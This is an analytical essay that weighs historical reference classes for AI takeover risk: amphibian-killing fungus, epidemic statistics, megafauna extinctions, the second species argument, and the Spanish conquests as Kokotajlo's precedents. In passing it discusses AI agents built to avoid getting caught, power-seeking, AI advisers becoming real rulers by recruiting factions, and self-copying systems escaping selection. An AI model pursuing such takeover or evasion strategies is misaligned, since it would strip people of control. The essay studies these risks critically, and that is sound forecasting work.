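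In some places, the fungus probably acted alongside other causes. *Silent Springs*, a review of a book on amphibian declines, warns against overstating the fungus's role, because habitat loss is the main cause of amphibian decline overall. *Infectious Disease, Endangerment, and Extinction* notes that the effects of disease are hard to separate from those of pollution, pesticides and radiation. The figure of 90 is therefore uncertain. But habitat loss does not easily explain deaths in protected forests, such as those of 1996.

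The most useful source on human disease is *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021), a statistical study of 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, 182 of them with known death tolls. The record ends in 1945 because vaccines and effective treatments changed the course of later epidemics. Marani and colleagues calculated intensity as deaths per thousand of the world's population per year. The influenza of 1918 to 1920 is the most intense in the record, at 5.7.

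The distribution of epidemic intensity has a heavy tail, like the one for nuclear accidents, with an exponent of 0.71, so an epidemic ten times as intense is about five times rarer. The number of epidemics per year varies much more, by a factor of nine. As a result, the yearly chance of an epidemic at least as intense as the 1918 influenza moved between 0.11 and 0.89 percent over four centuries. At the rate of outbreaks when that influenza struck, such an epidemic would occur once every 181 years on average, compared with once every 877 years at the rate from 2000 to 2019. If new diseases emerged three times as often as they did in 2000 to 2019, which Marani and colleagues think possible because of environmental change, the interval would fall to 292 years.

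None of these events comes near the 10 percent threshold for a catastrophe, so the forecaster has to extend the curve to get a base rate. An epidemic that killed 10 percent of people over three years would have an intensity of about 33 deaths per thousand people per year, nearly six times that of 1918. If the same tail continues that far, the rate of such epidemics is about one in 3,000 per year, or 3 percent per century. If the deaths all fell in a single year, the rate would be about one in 6,700 per year.

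These figures are rough because the curve has no data in that region and describes epidemics that medicine did little to stop. The paper is also inconsistent about milder events, giving the chance of living through a pandemic like Covid-19 as 38 percent in its summary and 17 percent in the main text. The journal has since attached a correction. An earlier conference abstract by Marani and colleagues estimated that pandemics that kill most of humanity occur less than 12,000 years apart, but it used yearly rates about twice as high as those they later published.

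### Why most victims survive

Most predators and pathogens don't wipe out the species they live on, partly because they depend on it. As an epidemic spreads, more of the people an infected person would meet are already immune or dead, so R falls. If R starts at 1.5, it drops to 1 once a third of the population is immune or dead, and the outbreak then shrinks. Even if the disease killed everyone it infected, the simplest epidemic model predicts that about 42 percent of people would escape infection, as long as survivors met fewer people as the population thinned. Predators face a similar limit, because they starve when prey become scarce, and the last few prey are usually the hardest to find.

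The other reason is coevolution, in which two species shape each other's evolution over many generations. Individuals that can better resist an enemy leave more offspring, and the enemy may become milder if victims that live longer infect more others. After Australia released the myxoma virus against its rabbits in 1950, the first strain killed over 99 percent of the rabbits it infected. Within a few years, less lethal strains had become more common and the rabbits were becoming more resistant.

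Both protections can fail. Victims that have never met an enemy of that kind have no inherited defence and may all die before they can evolve one. Birds on islands without predatory mammals often nest on the ground and show little fear. On Guam, the brown tree snake drove the Guam flycatcher extinct.

A predator or pathogen's dependence on a species stops protecting that species from extinction when the attacker has something else to live on. A rat that eats seeds, insects and eggs won't starve when eggs become scarce, so it can keep eating them until none are left. A pathogen can similarly survive in a reservoir, which is another host or place where it persists. The chytrid fungus infects more than 387 amphibian species, according to *Silent Springs*, so a frog species that has become too rare to sustain an epidemic of its own can still catch the fungus from a more common species nearby.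 *The Multifaceted Importance of Amphibians* notes that some viruses that kill amphibians last for long periods in water.

### Which of these conditions AI would meet

AI systems currently depend on people to operate the power stations, mines and factories that supply their electricity and chips. An AI system that killed most of humanity today would soon run out of power and spare parts, much like a pathogen without a reservoir, which declines as it kills its hosts. This protection would weaken as machines took over more of that work. If AI systems could maintain the whole supply chain themselves, their numbers would no longer fall when ours did.

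Dependence protects much less against takeover than against extinction. Many parasites keep their hosts alive for years while taking a share of what they produce. Needing human workers would give an AI system a reason to keep them alive, but not to leave them in charge.

People are naive in the sense that evolution didn't prepare us for an opponent that is software, but we don't depend on evolution for our defences. A company can change its security within days of an attack, whereas an island bird can only inherit a better reaction from its parents. People also live on every continent, while Scheele and colleagues found the heaviest losses among large frogs with small ranges. These are reasons to think humans would be harder to exterminate than most species in the ecological record.

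Conservationists can clear invasive rats from islands because the sea keeps new rats out. Computers on the internet are more like connected waterways, where attempts to eradicate invasive species have mostly failed.

### Natural selection among AI systems

The argument so far concerns how a given AI system would spread. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) considers what kind of system would come to predominate. He argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both claims hold, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

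Hendrycks supports the first claim with three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for evolution by natural selection. The members of a population must vary, later members must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. None of these conditions requires genes. Hendrycks argues that web browsers meet all three. Chrome's features won it more users, Internet Explorer dwindled, and Microsoft then built its new browser on Chrome's underlying technology. AI systems would meet them too, since companies customise models for different tasks, base new models on old ones and copy whatever sells. AI systems wouldn't have to reproduce, because resemblance is enough. Because a new version can appear within minutes, he expects evolution among AI systems to be very fast.

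Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, intentionally or not. One of his examples is a lion that kills the cubs of rival males. The lion isn't calculating anything, but lions that spared those cubs would leave fewer descendants. In his AI example, one company instructs its agent never to break the law, and another instructs its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy it. Some developers may build considerate systems, but less considerate ones will outcompete them.

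Correcting lax agents could offset this pressure. Suppose that half of all companies use the strict agent and half the lax one, and that the ratio of lax to strict users rises by 20 percent with each new version. After ten versions, the lax agent has 86 percent of the market. If inspectors or developers also find and correct a tenth of the lax agents in each round, the lax share settles at 40 percent. If they correct more than a sixth, it falls towards zero. The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites, splits the change in a trait into the same two effects, the faster spread of some variants and the change between a version and its successor. His conclusion follows if the first effect is larger.

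Hendrycks accepts that competition drives the process and that unprecedented global coordination could prevent it. Judging by the calculation, less coordination might be enough if inspectors can recognise the lax agents.

The most obvious objection is that people do the selecting. Cattle are far more docile than their wild ancestors because farmers have bred the docile ones for thousands of years. If customers prefer AI systems that are honest and obedient, competition will spread those traits. Hendrycks answers that a system can also spread by merely appearing useful. That answer is good where buyers can't check, as when an agent breaks a rule undetected, but poor where the faults are easy to see. The outcome therefore depends on inspection, as in the calculation.

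Another objection is that AI systems may vary too little for selection to shape them much. If a few companies run millions of identical copies of a few models, the companies' decisions matter more than any evolutionary pressure. Hendrycks, however, expects many customised agents with different goals.

His definition of selfishness is also very broad. Under it, an AI system that takes over a task and leaves a worker jobless is often selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also counts AI systems that help people build more intelligent but less understandable successors. Such behaviour may well spread, and may reduce human control over time, without any system deceiving or attacking anyone. The argument supports a gradual takeover better than a sudden catastrophe, and it gives no rate for either, because nobody has a record of populations of AI agents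 evolving to be selfish or failing to.

It also doesn't depend on AI systems copying themselves, since people copying them is enough. A system that could copy itself onto other machines without help would escape selection by its users, and researchers now test for that ability.

### Scoring the organisms

Rats and fungi have too little in common for a single score.

| Case | Autonomy | Goal-directedness | Replication | Strategic adaptation |
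|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black rat | yes | yes | yes | in part |
| Chytrid fungus | yes | no | yes | no |

Invasive species and new pathogens live, spread and multiply without anyone directing them. The rat is rated only "in part" for strategic adaptation because it avoids traps after a bad experience but doesn't anticipate where the trapper will put the next one.

The fungus spreads wherever water and the trade in live amphibians carry it. Like influenza, it may adapt to its hosts' defences, but it does not plan how to overcome them.

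## The arrival of humans and the extinction of large mammals

*Homo sapiens* was once a newly arrived species too. It spread from Africa to every continent except Antarctica, mostly within the last 60,000 years, and the largest animals died out in most of the places it reached. People who warn that AI could do to humans what humans did to other animals usually have these extinctions in mind. Early humans look like a closer comparison for AI than rats or fungi because they could plan, talk and make tools.

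### What died out, and where

Half of all mammal species heavier than 44 kilograms, and two thirds of their genera (groups of closely related species), went extinct between about 50,000 and 3,000 years ago, according to *Megafauna biomass tradeoff as a driver of Quaternary and future extinctions* (Barnosky, 2008). Biologists call such large animals megafauna.

The heaviest species were the most likely to die out. Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024), in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, count 57 species of plant-eating mammal that weighed a tonne or more. Only 11 survived: three elephants, four rhinoceroses, the hippopotamus, the giraffe and two kinds of wild cattle. Very few mammal species weighing one to nine kilograms died out. No other wave of extinctions in the past 66 million years was so heavily biased towards large animals.

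Losses also varied widely by region. The table's figure for the Americas comes from Nautilus' *What happens when giants disappear from ecosystems*, and the rest come from Svenning and colleagues.

| Region | Losses of large animals | When |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa and southern Asia | moderate | over a very long period |
| Europe and northern Asia | heavier | 60,000 to 5,000 years ago, at different times in different places |
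| North and South America | over 75% of mammals above 100 pounds | from 20,000–15,000 to as late as 7,000–5,000 years ago |
| Australia | every land species of 50 kg or more | mostly 60,000 to 40,000 years ago |
| Madagascar and New Zealand | total or nearly total | about 1,000 and 600 years ago |

Smith, Elliott Smith and colleagues (2023), in *After the mammoths*, estimate lower losses in Eurasia, only slightly above the normal background rate, as in Africa. But in both reviews, the worst losses came where no earlier human species had lived.

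### Hunters with other things to eat

Like rats, the people who spread across the world had many other things to eat, so their numbers didn't fall when mammoths became rare.

A simple model shows why this matters most for large animals. Let *N* be the size of a herd, *K* the number the land can feed, *r* the fastest yearly rate at which the herd can grow, and *h* the share that hunters kill each year. The herd then changes at the rate

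d*N*/d*t* = *rN*(1 − *N*/*K*) − *hN*.

If *h* is smaller than *r*, the herd settles at *K*(1 − *h*/*r*). If *h* is larger, the herd dies out. Hunters who lived on this herd alone would decline in number as it shrank, so *h* would fall and the herd might recover. If they also eat other foods, *h* can stay the same until the last animal is killed.

Suppose that deer can increase by 35 percent a year and elephants by 7 percent, and that hunters kill 10 percent of each every year. The deer would settle at 71 percent of their old number, while a herd of 10,000 elephants would die out in under 300 years. If the hunters killed 8 percent of the elephants, extinction would take about 700 years, and at 6 percent, a seventh of the herd would survive indefinitely. So a small change in hunting can determine whether a slow-breeding species survives, and hunters can destroy one without intending to or even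 noticing.

The real declines were often slower than in this example. The sites in South America where people killed megafauna span about 10,000 years, so Svenning and colleagues reject the idea that hunters swept through a continent in a few centuries. They expect a long decline if human populations grew and weapons improved gradually.

### Hunting or climate

The extinctions overlap with the end of the last ice age, and researchers have argued for decades over how much the climate contributed. In *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change*, Sandom, Faurby and colleagues (2014) ran the first global test with country-level data and found that losses were heaviest where humans and their relatives had been present for the shortest time.

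Svenning and colleagues add that the same kinds of animal had survived earlier ice ages, some of them colder. Relatives of the elephant lived in North America through 16 million years of changing climate before they vanished. In eastern North America, spores of fungi that grow on dung became scarce in the sediment before the sharp cooling that some researchers blame for the extinctions. Mastodons, one of these relatives, matured earlier during their last thousand years, whereas hungry animals mature later.

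Large mammals that survived also declined as humans spread. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* reconstructs the past population sizes of 139 living species from their genomes. Populations fell in 91 percent of them, and the timing matches the spread of *Homo sapiens* better than changes in climate.

These studies are less independent than they look. Svenning co-wrote the 2014 test. Juraj Bergman, who led the genome study, and Rhys Lemoine, who led a recent modelling study that attributed the extinctions to humans, are both co-authors of the 2024 review. *Destructive by nature?*, an essay from December 2025, points out that Stewart and colleagues attributed the extinctions to climate using a rival model. It also stresses how rarely archaeologists find human remains or tools together with megafauna.

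Papers from 2026 haven't settled the dispute. *Smilodon sabertooth bite marks, new perspectives on prey-predator models*, published in July, calls the evidence for South America inconclusive, and *Warming, thresholds and extinctions*, from August, notes that researchers have dated few extinctions directly. Nobody has found a kill site in Australia, and *Australia's First Peoples* (2025) weakens the case there a little further. It concludes that a cut on an extinct kangaroo's leg bone, which an earlier team had interpreted differently, was made after the bone had dried out or fossilised, so it can't be a mark of butchery.

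Extinctions on islands are the hardest to explain by climate. New Zealand's giant flightless birds, the moas, survived the whole ice age but disappeared soon after people landed, when the climate was fairly stable. Humans probably caused a large part of the losses on the continents too, though nobody can say how large. Human arrival therefore eliminated at most half of large mammal species, and a much smaller share of mammal species of all sizes. Freitas-Groff uses megafauna losses as one base rate for AI, and some of the forecasters in a later study also started from them.

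### The second species argument

Two well-known comparisons apply this record to AI. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the term "the gorilla problem" for the question of whether humans can keep control in a world with much more intelligent machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked in 2015 why chimpanzees and Neanderthals had not switched humanity off, even though they had reason to. He answered that humans can anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent machine would do this better. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* collects both passages ("x-risk" is short for existential risk).

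The argument takes its name from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who wrote in 2020 that humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. A version that AI Impacts published for readers to vote on has four steps:

1. Humans dominate other animals mainly because they are better at thinking and at coordinating with each other.
2. If a species appeared that was better at these things than humans, it would come to dominate humans in the same way.
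3. AI will in effect be such a species.
4. Therefore AI will dominate humans.

The extinctions give some support to the first step, since a species with these abilities reached one landmass after another and large animals died out afterwards. But humans were the newcomer in every case, and to learn whether intelligence made the difference, we would need to compare newcomers that had more or less of it. Rats have contributed to dozens of extinctions on islands, so a newcomer doesn't need human-level intelligence to help cause them.

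The second step is an extrapolation, because no species has ever overtaken humans. The extinct animals are also a poor comparison for us, since they could not study the hunters or organise against them. The third step is a claim about AI, which fossils cannot support or refute.

Domination does not have to mean extinction either. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that agents with conflicting goals, including different species, have often settled into arrangements that were not catastrophic. Half of the large mammal species survived, but the genome study estimates that the total number of large animals fell by 92 to 95 percent over 50,000 years. The record therefore fits a takeover better than a catastrophe.

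Ngo's own version also depends on AI systems pursuing large-scale goals of their own and on those goals conflicting with ours. He was less confident of both premises than of the claim that such systems, if people built them, would gain control. The extinctions are mostly relevant to this last claim.

### Chimpanzees and mice

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, takes the danger seriously but calls the argument from other species "far from airtight". He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet the fate of mice has never depended on chimpanzees. AI Impacts makes the same point with elephants and beetles. If intelligence generally brought dominance, each intelligent species should have some power over the less intelligent ones, but most have none.

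The extinction record strengthens the objection that a more intelligent species does not always control the fate of a less intelligent one. Humans are far more intelligent than mice, yet house mice spread around the world with us against our wishes. Humans did the most damage to animals that were worth hunting and slow to breed. We are also slow to breed, but an AI system would have no use for our meat, so the more relevant question is whether it would have a use for the land, energy or materials we live on.

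One reply is that dominance begins only above some threshold. Chimpanzees can pass on and improve their technology across generations far less than humans can. On this view, the gap between chimpanzees and mice matters little because both are below the threshold. This is plausible, but a threshold that only one species has crossed is hard to distinguish from something peculiar to that species.

It also credits culture rather than individual intelligence. Carlsmith notes that a single human without education or help would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Svenning and colleagues offer some supporting evidence. They suggest that differences in culture and population density explain why only the spread of *Homo sapiens* brought severe extinctions across most of the world, although earlier human species were also capable hunters of big game.

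If culture is the cause, there is still reason to worry about AI. Developers can copy an AI system and move information between systems far more easily than people can teach each other, and Carlsmith expects that AI agents could also form groups and build technology. But humans would keep their own culture and have other AI systems to help them, while mammoths had neither. The comparison doesn't show which side would benefit more.

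Carlsmith thinks a more important difference is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will control much of how AI systems are developed. He is still worried because a capable agent with almost any goal has an incentive to gain power, which helps it reach the goal, and to resist losing it. This argument doesn't depend on comparisons with animals. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5 percent, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 percent. He reached the first figure by estimating the probability of each step of his argument, without using a base rate from animal extinctions.

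### A competitor that people design

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett draws much stronger conclusions from the difference in origin. Humans were not designed to suit mammoths, whereas companies build AI systems to do jobs that people want done, train them on human writing, inspect them and sell them to customers who can choose something else. Barnett therefore expects AI systems to share many of our concepts and to fit into society as they improve. He doesn't claim that they will certainly be safe, but he objects that comparisons with aliens and wild animals suggest a detailed model of AI where none exists.

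He also thinks people pick these comparisons for their effect. Someone who compares an AI system to a baby chimpanzee that may one day maul its owner could equally have chosen a golden retriever. He says a comparison can serve as a reference class only if the forecaster gathers all the relevant cases, not only the frightening ones.

A forecaster could reasonably start from species that humans have shaped, such as dogs, cattle, sheep and horses. None of these has taken control from people, so they are a much more reassuring comparison than mammoths. But people have never bred an animal to be more intelligent than they are, so domestication provides no evidence about the most important case, an AI more intelligent than its makers.

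Critics of Barnett replied that his own picture relies on an analogy. An AI that is "born" into society and learns from its surroundings sounds like a child, which readers may find reassuring. Barnett answered that he had offered the picture only to show what he expected, and had said so. The critics also defended analogies, arguing that an open comparison at least lets readers see which assumptions someone is making.

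A stronger reply is that designing a system may give developers limited control over it. AI Impacts describes developers starting with a random system and repeatedly modifying it towards the behaviour they want, without understanding the mechanism that results. Carlsmith finds the comparison with evolution sobering, because natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, and those people went on to invent contraception. Barnett thinks that learning within a person's lifetime is at least as good a comparison, and nobody has shown that evolution is the better one. Carlsmith and Hendrycks also worry that a system with dangerous goals may still look attractive to buyers.

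I think Barnett's objection succeeds against the third step of the argument as written. AI is not a species that arrives from elsewhere, and a forecaster who applies the megafauna rate unchanged ignores this. But the objection doesn't establish how much lower the rate should be.

Barnett also expects progress to be gradual, and the pattern of extinctions by continent is relevant to that. Africa's large animals lived alongside human ancestors for millions of years while those ancestors slowly became better hunters, and fewer species died out there than in Australia, where skilled hunters arrived suddenly. The African animals may have had time to adapt. But the most vulnerable African species may have died out before the period that researchers usually count, in which case slow change only spread the losses over a longer time.

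### Neanderthals and other humans

Neanderthals resembled us much more than mammoths did. Their brains were about as large as ours, they made tools, and they hunted the same animals as the modern humans who moved into Europe. Neanderthals died out about 40,000 years ago, several thousand years after modern humans arrived.

Nobody knows why the Neanderthals disappeared. Competition for game, violence, new diseases and abrupt changes in climate are all possible causes, and Neanderthals were so few and so inbred that a run of bad luck might have been enough. They had survived earlier cold periods, which counts against climate as the only cause, and a similar argument applies to mammoths. "Extinction" may not be quite the right word, because modern humans absorbed some Neanderthals. Most people with ancestors from outside Africa carry roughly 2 percent Neanderthal DNA.

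Freitas-Groff considered including a base rate for extinctions among human species but decided that the evidence was too unclear. He thought that *Homo sapiens* might have caused the extinction of one of the roughly 18 species in our genus, the Neanderthals, which gives a rate of about 6 percent. He considered the case for a second, the small *Homo floresiensis* of Indonesia, rough, and thought climate change was the best-supported explanation for most of the others.

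But most of those species died out before *Homo sapiens* spread beyond Africa, so they were never exposed to it. About 60,000 years ago there were at least four other kinds of human: Neanderthals, their Asian relatives the Denisovans, *Homo floresiensis*, and *Homo luzonensis* in the Philippines. None of them survives as a separate population. If we count only the human species alive when ours spread, the rate of disappearance is 100 percent, though the cause is uncertain in every case. There is no proof that the two island species ever met ours. A forecaster could defend almost any number between 6 and 100 percent, so this class adds little to an estimate, even though it contains the creatures most like us.

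### Scoring the newcomers

The party that corresponds to AI here is *Homo sapiens* as it spread.

| Case | Autonomy | Goal-directedness | Replication | Strategic adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens* among large mammals | yes | yes | yes, slowly | yes |

People hunted large mammals for food, and the extinctions were a side effect. People replicate slowly, with a generation of about 25 years compared with a few months for a rat, but over thousands of years this was fast enough to fill continents. They score "yes" for strategic adaptation because a hunter who digs a pit or sets a fire acts on what the animals are likely to do next.

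The animals could flee or become wary, but they could not work out what the hunters would try next. The case therefore falls between the organism class and the rival-agent class, because the newcomers had all four properties but the animals did not plan. Only the Neanderthals and other humans could have responded with strategies of their own, and they left no account of whether they did.

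## The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru

The Aztecs and the Incas, unlike the mammoths, could work out what the newcomers wanted and organise against them, and people on both sides left accounts of the conquests. Both empires still fell to expeditions that began with a few hundred Spaniards. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) used the two conquests to argue that an AI system could take over the world without starting out very powerful. The force sizes below are his. He took them from Wikipedia, and the figures for the native armies are especially rough.

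### Mexico, 1519 to 1521

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, in defiance of the governor of Cuba. The Aztec empire had several million people, many of whom lived in conquered cities and resented paying tribute. Its capital, Tenochtitlan, stood on an island in a lake and had over 200,000 inhabitants. On the way there, Cortés fought some peoples and allied with others, most importantly the Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs who fought him before joining him.

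The emperor, Moctezuma, received Cortés in the capital. Cortés took him hostage and ruled through him for several months. In 1520 the governor of Cuba sent a force twice the size of Cortés's, under Pánfilo de Narváez, to arrest him. Cortés surprised it on the coast and took the survivors into his own army. Meanwhile the Spaniards he had left in the capital massacred nobles at a festival, and the city rose against them. Cortés got back in, but soon had to fight his way out at night with heavy losses. Moctezuma died during the rising, and Spanish and Indigenous accounts disagree about who killed him.

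Smallpox reached the capital that autumn and killed Moctezuma's successor within a few months. Cortés regrouped in Tlaxcala and had a small fleet built for the lake. In May 1521 he besieged Tenochtitlan with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 allied warriors, against perhaps 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. The city fell in August, a little over two years after the landing. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with most of their allies.

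### Peru, 1532 to 1572

Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Several years earlier, an epidemic, probably smallpox that had spread overland from Spanish settlements, had killed the emperor and his heir, and two surviving sons had fought a civil war over the throne. One of them, Atahualpa, had just won when Pizarro asked for a meeting and promised that he came in peace. Atahualpa arrived with a largely unarmed retinue, which the Spaniards ambushed, and they captured him. His army was nearby but did not attack, perhaps because the Spaniards might have killed him in response.

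Pizarro gave orders through the captured emperor, Atahualpa, for months, then killed him and took the capital, Cuzco, with the help of Inca factions. A puppet ruler, Manco Inca, rebelled in 1536 and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he could not retake Cuzco. The Spaniards fought a civil war in the same years. Manco's successors held out in the mountains until 1572. The Spaniards had captured the emperor in an evening and reached the capital in a year, but they took forty years to gain full control.

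### Weapons, disease, division and experience

Two other ventures help separate the causes. Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal from 1506 to 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Hernando de Soto, who had been with Pizarro when he captured Atahualpa, landed in Florida in 1539 with roughly 600 men and marched through what is now the south-eastern United States. He died during the march in 1542, and about half of his men survived.

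| Venture | Better weapons | Epidemic among defenders | Local allies | Earlier experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés in Mexico | yes | from 1520 | very many | some | took the empire |
| Pizarro in Peru | yes | before he arrived | many | yes | took the empire |
| Afonso in the Indian Ocean | slightly | no | yes | yes | took several ports |
| De Soto in North America | yes | uncertain | few, briefly | yes | failed |

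Weapons explain how small groups of Spaniards survived battles against much larger armies. After reading more history, Kokotajlo ranked horses first, then steel armour and steel weapons, then guns. In his 2020 talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said the guns took two minutes to reload. Many Spaniards also swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and nearly as good. The fleet on the lake may have been indispensable. But de Soto's men also had steel and horses, and they failed to conquer the territory they invaded.

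Disease killed rulers and commanders as well as soldiers, and in Peru it set off the civil war. In Mexico it also killed many of Cortés's Tlaxcalan allies, so it weakened both sides. It came too late to explain how Cortés first took control of Tenochtitlan, though it may well have helped him win the later siege.

Only about one in a hundred of the soldiers who besieged Tenochtitlan were Spanish, and the two armies that fought in Mexico were perhaps similar in size. It is therefore misleading to describe the fighting as a small force conquering a large empire. The main thing to explain is how the Spaniards came to rule the allies who made up the rest of the winning side.

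Experience partly explains the Spanish conquests. The Spaniards had conquered Caribbean islands before they reached Mexico, and Pizarro consulted Cortés before he sailed, whereas the Incas knew nothing of what had happened to the Aztecs. If Atahualpa had known, he probably would not have come to the meeting as he did. Japan was also far behind Western powers in technology in the 1850s, but its rulers knew what those powers had done to China, and it modernised without being conquered.

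De Soto had as much experience as anyone and used the same tactic of taking chiefs hostage, but he faced many separate chiefdoms rather than an empire, so capturing one chief gave him little hold over the next. The Maya, who lived in many small states, were also harder to subdue than the Aztecs, and their last kingdom held out until 1697. Four cases are too few to show how much each cause contributed, but they suggest that better weapons and experience were not enough without a central ruler to seize or discontented subjects to recruit.

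### Kokotajlo's argument and the replies to it

Kokotajlo was answering people who thought that an AI system could take over only if it had more power than the rest of the world combined. He considers the conquistadors counterexamples. They had a tiny fraction of the world's resources and only a modest edge in technology and cunning, knew little about the places they invaded, and quarrelled bitterly among themselves.

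Kokotajlo's explanation in the talk was that a takeover consists of getting people to obey you. A would-be ruler defeats one rival, recruits that rival's followers, and uses them against the next, so he never has to be stronger than everyone at once. An AI system could do something similar. One human faction with AI advisers might defeat the others, and the advisers might end up as the real rulers, using the humans who obeyed them to put down the rest.

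Matthew Barnett replied that disease was the main reason the Spanish won. He cited estimates that smallpox killed 60 to 90 percent of the Incas, and noted that Europeans did not conquer most of inland Africa, where people had immunity to European diseases, until the late nineteenth century. But Africa is a poor test of this claim, because malaria killed Europeans there in large numbers, and many African armies had iron weapons and some had horses.

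Kokotajlo replied that Afonso had no help from disease, and that even if disease had cut the strength of the American empires by 90 percent, an invader outnumbered 10,000 to one would still have been outnumbered 1,000 to one. Barnett answered that Afonso had mostly taken trading ports. More importantly, he argued that a society that loses 90 percent of its people doesn't function as a smaller version of itself, because the chain of command collapses and survivors can't coordinate. The two disagree about whether a society's power falls in proportion to its population or much faster.

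The siege of Tenochtitlan is some evidence against Barnett's position. The city had lost two rulers and a large part of its population within a year, but it still held out for more than two months. The 90 percent figure is also too high for the time of the conquest, because losses on that scale took about a century of repeated epidemics. But the 1,000 to one ratio doesn't support Kokotajlo's argument in Mexico, where, by his own figures, the armies were similar in size.

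Kokotajlo once added the caveat that his conclusion held "in times of chaos & disruption, at least", but he withdrew it after reading three long histories. The caveat seems right to me, because the Spaniards arrived in Peru just after a civil war and found subject cities in Mexico ready to revolt. Kokotajlo's better point is that such conditions are common, so a patient invader could wait for them.

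Another critic objected that the Spaniards hadn't really conquered anyone by the 1530s. They worked through local elites, kept the existing systems of tribute, and controlled most people only much later. Rebellions continued in Mexico until 1933. Kokotajlo answered that what matters is when the losing side loses its last realistic chance to expel the newcomers, even if the worst consequences come decades later. This seems the right test for AI as well, though that moment is hard to identify at the time. Manco Inca still thought he could win in 1536, and he came close.

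The comparison with AI is weakest on experience. Kokotajlo concedes that no AI system would have practice at taking over a world, and suggests that intelligence might substitute for it. Unlike Atahualpa, the people facing an AI system would have read about deceptions like Pizarro's, and they already test AI systems for them. But a system trained on human writing would know far more about people than Pizarro knew about the Incas.

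### Counting the failures

Kokotajlo denies that he picked his cases to suit his conclusion. He says he had not heard of Afonso when he began writing, but predicted from Cortés and Pizarro that there would be similar stories from the same period, looked for one, and found Afonso's. He adds that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, and that there was no other region comparable to the Indian Ocean where the Portuguese could have failed.

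The search was a fair test of whether other such conquests had happened, but it couldn't show how often attempts failed, because it looked only for successful conquerors. Afonso himself failed to take Aden, the port near the mouth of the Red Sea, in 1513, and Chinese fleets defeated the Portuguese off the south coast of China in 1521 and 1522. When an audience member at his talk asked about failed conquistadors, Kokotajlo guessed that "a half dozen to a dozen" parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died.

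This does not undermine his stated conclusion, because he claims only that such a takeover is "occasionally possible", and one success is enough to show that. But forecasters also need the failures to estimate a base rate. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a later essay that matches AI risks to historical analogies, has the same gap, since its section on takeover includes Cortés, Pizarro, the Portuguese, the Normans and the East India Company, all of whom won.

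Some of the missing cases are in Florida, which then meant much of south-eastern North America. The University of West Florida's *The Settlement of Spanish Florida* lists seven attempts to found a settlement there between 1521 and 1566, two of them French. Only San Agustín, now St Augustine, lasted. The list omits the expeditions of Narváez, de Soto and the missionary Luis Cancer, which failed before founding anything. Narváez, the captain whom Cortés had beaten in 1520, marched inland with about 300 men in 1528. Four members of his expedition reached Mexico eight years later.

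Size doesn't explain these failures. Tristán de Luna landed in 1559 with 1,500 people, including 540 soldiers and about 100 Aztec warriors, according to American Heritage. Pizarro had fewer than a third as many soldiers. Luna also brought plenty of food, because relying on local supplies had helped to ruin de Soto. A hurricane then sank most of the fleet with much of the food still aboard, and the Spaniards abandoned the settlement in 1561.

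| What the forecaster counts | Attempts | Empires or regions taken | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico and Peru only | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Adding six Spanish military ventures in Florida | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| Adding the French, the missionary and a second Spanish town | 12 | 2 | 17% |

San Agustín counts as a failure in the last two rows because the Spaniards held a town there and not the region. If it counts as a takeover, the rates become 38 and 25 percent. Kokotajlo's guess of six to twelve failures, with Mexico and Peru as the successes, gives a rate of 14 to 25 percent, though he may have had in mind some of the same expeditions as those in the table.

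There is no agreed figure, partly because it's unclear what counts as an attempt. A missionary with a few companions was not trying to conquer Florida, and many expeditions set out to trade or explore and would have turned to conquest only if they had found a society that was rich and weak. Parties that vanished left few records. The attempts also weren't independent, since Pizarro copied Cortés and de Soto had served under Pizarro, so twelve expeditions provide less evidence than twelve independent trials would.

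The choice of exposure unit matters even more, because long resistance lowers the rate of takeover per decade much more than the rate of eventual takeover. Portuguese traders had a fort on the West African coast by 1482, but most of the interior stayed independent until the 1880s. A society that lost its independence after 400 years of contact had a takeover rate of 2.5 percent per decade, whereas the Aztecs lost theirs in the first three years. But by 1914 only Ethiopia and Liberia were still independent, so a forecaster who counts African societies and sets no time limit gets a rate close to 100 percent. By the 1880s the invaders also had machine guns, steamships and quinine, so the late conquests are weak evidence of what a modest advantage can achieve.

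### How many people died

In *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*, Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019) combined several methods of estimating the population of the Americas. They concluded that the arrival of Europeans led to 56 million deaths by 1600. Pruitt (2019) reported for History that the starting population was about 60 million, so around 90 percent died.

According to Vice, most of the deaths came from smallpox, measles and other introduced diseases, and a smaller share from war, slavery and famine. The deaths probably cannot be divided exactly among these causes, because people whom the Spaniards had driven from their fields or forced into mines were more likely to die of an infection.

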